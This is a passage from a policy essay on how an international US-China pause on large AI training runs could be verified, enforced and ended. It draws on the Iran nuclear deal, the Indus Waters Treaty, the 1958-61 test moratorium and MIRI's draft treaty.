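No outsider could penalize the United States for leaving the Iran nuclear deal. The Security Council had endorsed the deal, but the United States could veto any measure against itself. Snapback was useless to Iran because it could only restore sanctions on Iran. Curtis and Lincy (2020), in *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism*, note that the negotiators had designed the procedure for Iranian violations, not Iranian complaints. Iran's main remedy was to stop complying itself, and in 2019 it began to exceed the deal's limits step by step.

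The Europeans could not replace what Washington had withdrawn, either. The European Union forbade its companies to obey the renewed American sanctions and supported a special channel for trade with Iran. Large companies left Iran anyway, because they had far more to lose in the American market. The channel did not complete its first transaction, a shipment of medical goods, until March 2020.

Iran's concessions were also harder to reverse than those of the United States. Iran needed years to rebuild what it had given up, while an American president could restore sanctions with a signature. In an AI agreement, a leading power that had promised only to hold back would be in a similar position to the United States in 2018, with little to lose by leaving. If both sides had given the guarantor a deposit, it could at least keep the deposit of a side that left.

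The dispute procedure stalled after Britain, France and Germany triggered it on January 14, 2020. Ten days later, the European Union's foreign-policy chief, Josep Borrell, extended the first 15-day stage, and he soon said he would "continuously postpone" its end because the aim was to preserve the deal. He had good reason to be reluctant. Iran had stated in the text of the deal that it might stop complying altogether if sanctions returned, so reimposing them could destroy the agreement they were meant to protect. For AI, Daley proposes graduated consequences, starting with extra inspections or the suspension of some market access, which would give governments penalties they could use without ending the deal.

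Parts of the procedure were also unfinished. Curtis and Lincy point out that the deal did not explain how to choose the independent third member of the advisory board. Iran and the Europeans also disagreed about whether the deadlines had started to run, since Iran maintained that it had already triggered the procedure over the American exit. A guarantor could prevent that dispute by keeping an official register of complaints and the dates they arrived.

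The American exit also raised the question of who may still complain. Washington gave up its seat on the Joint Commission when it stopped participating, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In August 2020 it nevertheless tried to start snapback, arguing that the Council's resolution still named it as a participant. Nearly all the other Council members rejected this. An AI treaty should include an explicit rule that a party that leaves loses the right to accuse the other.

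### Snapback in 2025 and after

Britain, France and Germany did not start snapback until August 28, 2025, more than five years after their first complaint. By then Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, and American officials had put its breakout time at one or two weeks in 2024. A 65-day procedure that would have been fast enough in 2016 was much too slow. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June, before snapback began.

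The Europeans had to decide before the deal ended, because the Council's power to restore the sanctions was due to lapse on October 18. On September 19, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

Snapback worked as the negotiators had intended, but Russia and China could still refuse to carry out the sanctions. In June 2026, a group of Arab and Western governments called on all UN members to implement them fully (Arab News, *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile*, 2026). In September, China and Russia blocked the work of the UN committee that oversees the sanctions by again rejecting its legitimacy (Kossaify, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, 2026). An AI guarantee that triggers a penalty automatically could likewise fail to enforce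 it if other countries have to carry it out. A deposit is less exposed to this risk because only its holder has to act.

Inspection has fared worse. The IAEA has had no access to key sites since the strikes of June 2025, and a new war that began on February 28, 2026 caused further damage, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council on September 9, the first such referral in 20 years, but observers considered this largely symbolic because China and Russia could veto new sanctions.

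In November the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the previous year but never let it inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A few days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026). The detection stage, which had been short when inspectors could visit daily, now had no upper limit. An AI agreement needs a separate deadline for access, perhaps two or three days, after which continued denial of access counts as a breach, whatever the site contains.

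The timetable did not cause the deal to fail. The limits held for more than two years, and the inspectors did their work. Better deadlines might have prompted the Europeans to act sooner after 2019, but they would not have kept the United States in the deal.

### Outside judges between India and Pakistan

The Indus Waters Treaty shows how long third-party dispute settlement can last between nuclear rivals, and how it can end. India and Pakistan signed it in 1960 with the World Bank's help, dividing the six rivers of the Indus basin between them. If their commissioners cannot settle a dispute, it can go to a neutral expert or a court of arbitration, which the Bank helps to appoint. The treaty survived several wars.

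Pakistan brought a case over an Indian hydroelectric project on the Kishenganga river in 2010, and the court issued its final award in December 2013. That was slow, but dams are also slow to build. An interim order in 2011 barred India from building permanent works on the riverbed that might prevent the river's full flow from being restored. Like switching off suspect chips, this kept the outcome reversible while the judges worked.

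In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India announced it was holding the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance". The treaty has no clause that lets one side suspend it. The World Bank's president said the Bank was only a facilitator. The arbitrators ruled that India's announcement did not remove their authority, but India rejected the ruling. Nobody had promised to penalise a party that walked away. An arbitrator for an AI pause would face the same difficulty if a crisis over Taiwan gave either side a reason to leave, unless a guarantor already held something of value to that side.

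### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's treaty team tried to write much faster procedures in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025. Their proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the limit in the example agreement. The technical body and the two powers' own verification efforts would supply the evidence, but it would be judged by an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China.

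A party accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Council called for a challenge inspection, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. If the Council then found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes.

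Even these deadlines seem slow compared with the draft's estimates of training speed. A cluster equivalent to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach the limit in about 1.2 days, before the accused had to acknowledge the complaint. A cluster equivalent to 1,000 would take just under 12 days.

This matters less than it seems, because the drafters deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous. At the same speed, the 10,000 chips would need more than three years for a run of 10²⁷ operations. With a low limit, the breach happens long before the breakout, which gives the judges time. But a low limit also forbids a great deal of harmless training, and the margin shrinks as algorithms improve.

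The more serious weakness is that the Council decides by consensus, so either power could block a challenge inspection of its own territory, a finding against itself or any penalty. The Council also has no deadline for its decisions, although the earlier steps in the procedure are quick.

If the Council is deadlocked, a member state with credible evidence could still take Protective Actions on its own. In practice, the United States and China would enforce the treaty against each other, and no one else would have enough power to act as a guarantor. Other members could file complaints and request inspections, and the Council could invite them to its discussions, but they would have no vote unless it admitted them. The technical body's director could tighten some limits for 30 days in an emergency.

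An independent arbitrator could fill this gap under a rule modeled on snapback. The arbitrator would rule within, say, 15 days, and the ruling would stand unless both powers voted to overturn it within another five days. The accused power could then not veto a ruling against it. Washington and Beijing would find this hard to accept, but a party that intends to comply also gains from knowing that its rival can't block a ruling.

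Outsiders matter more where the MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft deals with countries that do not sign. Members would offer these countries access to their computing clusters for approved uses if they joined. If a country stayed out, members would ban imports of its AI services, deny it chips and forbid their own researchers to help it. A country that moved towards superintelligence could face sanctions, then cyberattacks, then the seizure or destruction of its hardware. These measures depend on the members' power, since a treaty cannot create duties for a country that never agreed to it.

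A short pause may not need such a policy. According to the draft, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up with the United States and China if both halted development. A twelve-month pause would end before then, so its guarantor could leave third countries out of the penalty clause and watch only for parties that move their forbidden work abroad.

A party could leave MIRI's treaty on twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to disable its large chip clusters or remove them from its territory. MIRI concedes that such terms are hard to enforce. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and it is hard to imagine the United States dismantling its data centres if it withdrew. MIRI also mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let each power shut down the other's chips, or hosting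 important hardware in third countries.

### What accumulates during a pause

Even if nobody cheats, conditions will change during a pause, because factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better ways to use them. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose a party has doubled its largest cluster during the pause, from 100,000 chips to 200,000 (invented figures). The last column shows how long that party would need to train a model as capable as one that took 10²⁷ operations at the start of the pause.

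| Yearly fall in computing needed | Chips needed to train it in a year | Days needed with 200,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32,000 | 58 |
| 3 times | 10,600 | 19 |
| 60 times | 530 | 1 |

A guarantor with a 50-day response would therefore be too slow by the end of the pause if algorithms had improved even threefold. The parties can lower the limit on training as algorithms improve, so that a breach occurs earlier, but they cannot make the chips slower. They could also have new chips stored under seal until the pause ended, so that neither side restarted with a much larger cluster than it had declared.

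Either side may prepare to be the first to resume, and much of the preparation is legal. A company can collect data, write code, test it in small runs and connect more power without breaking a limit on large training runs. Its rival sees the preparations and has to match them.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed a moratorium on nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961 without a treaty, inspectors or a guarantor. On August 30, 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It began two days later and had exploded more than 50 devices by early November. A series that large takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have begun preparing while the moratorium still held. The United States answered with underground tests in September but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

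Inspectors might have warned of those preparations, but no rule forbade them. For AI, the guarantor could publish agreed measures of each side's readiness, such as the number of chips installed and the power connected to them. This would make a surprise restart harder and might calm a government that was overestimating its rival, though both sides could still prepare.

### Ending on a fixed date

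A fixed date is the simplest way to end the pause. Everyone knows when the pause will end, and neither side can extend it by refusing to agree. But both sides will try to resume the paused work as soon as it ends, and each has reason to start a little earlier.

The guarantor's response time makes this worse. If detecting, judging and penalising a breach takes 165 days, a party that starts a forbidden run after day 200 will face no penalty before the pause ends on day 365. With a 50-day response, the unprotected period starts on day 315. A party that starts on day 330 with 200,000 chips would have completed 35 days of a 58-day run by the time the pause ends and its rival begins.

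The guarantor therefore has to keep its authority and the deposits for some time after the pause's last day. It would check the records of the final months, and any party that had started early would still lose its deposit. Holding the deposits for another 60 days would cover a 50-day response. The guarantor also has to stay interested that long, which is harder if an outsider's influence fades, as Beardsley argued. A fixed end date does not ease the trailing power's fear of what the leader will do next, and the Iran deal suggests that an expiry date can weaken support for an agreement years in advance.

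### Resuming in stages

The parties could instead raise the limit in steps. For example, it might double to 2 × 10²⁷ operations at month 12, double again at months 14 and 16, and end at month 18. A party that jumped ahead would gain less than if the whole limit ended at once on a fixed date, because its rival could already train fairly large models. This follows Fearon's result that bargains hold when power shifts in small steps. Each step must last longer than the guarantor's response time, so two-month steps would work with a 50-day response but not a 165-day one.

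The guarantor has the most to do under this plan. Before each step, it would confirm that both sides had stayed within the previous limit, and it would return part of the deposit as the risk fell. If it returned everything at the first step, no deposit would be left to secure the later ones.

Choosing what should trigger each step is delicate. The Iran deal tied some milestones to a date and others to an IAEA report. One milestone, Transition Day, was to come after eight years or when the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, whichever was earlier. The IAEA never reached that conclusion, so Transition Day came at the eight-year mark, in October 2023. The Europeans kept their sanctions anyway because Iran had broken the nuclear limits.

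If an AI agreement ended the pause on a set date or when a certificate was issued, whichever came first, a side that cheated could wait for the date. If it required both, either side could block the restart by making accusations that delayed the certificate. A better rule might be that the next step takes effect on its date unless the arbitrator has already found a breach or ordered a short delay to finish a case, so that an accusation alone would not hold it up.

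### Renewing by consent

Under renewal by consent, the pause ends after twelve months unless both governments agree to continue. This lets them decide based on what they have learned about the technology and each other. It also gives each a veto over continuing, which the leading power will be tempted to use if the trailing power has been catching up. If instead the pause continued until both agreed to end it, it would bind a party that had come to regard the limit as dangerous, and that party might then leave openly.

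Governments tend to leave renewal decisions late. Washington and Moscow extended New START, a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, two days before it would have expired in February 2021. In an AI pause, both sides would spend the last weeks preparing to race in case the talks failed, and each could take the other's preparations as evidence that it had decided not to renew. The parties should therefore have to decide at least 60 days before the pause ends, while the deposits are still in place.

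A guarantor, or a separate mediator, could ask each government privately whether it would renew if the other did. It would announce the answers only if both said yes. A government that wanted to continue could then say so without looking weak, which is valuable if both are in a trust dilemma. The guarantor should not penalise a refusal to renew, because refusing is not a breach. Its job would be to keep the limit in force until the last day and report the facts both sides need to decide whether to renew.

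Of the three plans, staged resumption seems the safest after a twelve-month pause, because it never leaves both sides waiting to resume at full speed at the same moment. The governments can still consider renewing the pause before the first step. If they agree to renew it, the first step moves back; otherwise, the steps begin on schedule.

### What governments can still restrain

A longer pause may not be safer. *The Closing Window* sorts the ways governments could lose control of AI by how hard they would be to reverse. Governments could in principle reverse a refusal to accept inspectors or a lack of credible penalties. Hardware that has spread too widely to track would be difficult to recover. Algorithmic improvements and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse.

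Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban may stockpile chips before it begins, so a long negotiation could leave inspectors with more to find. He also thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require some limits on research. If progress is near the bottom of his range, a twelve-month pause without research limits could still work with a lower training limit and a faster response. If progress is near the top, the guarantor might have little left to guarantee by the end, since a few hundred chips could do what had needed 32,000. Because the range is so wide, the parties should measure progress during the pause rather than rely on a forecast made at signing.

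Barnett sees no reliable way to know in advance when governments will pass a point of no return. He works for an organisation that wants a long halt, and his advice to act early fits that aim, but anyone drafting an end date faces the same uncertainty. It also suggests relaxing the rules in stages. The parties could first allow larger training runs in monitored data centres, where inspectors can stop a run or a guarantor can ask the data centre to do so. They could let companies publish the resulting models or move them to unmonitored chips only later, because a guarantor cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.
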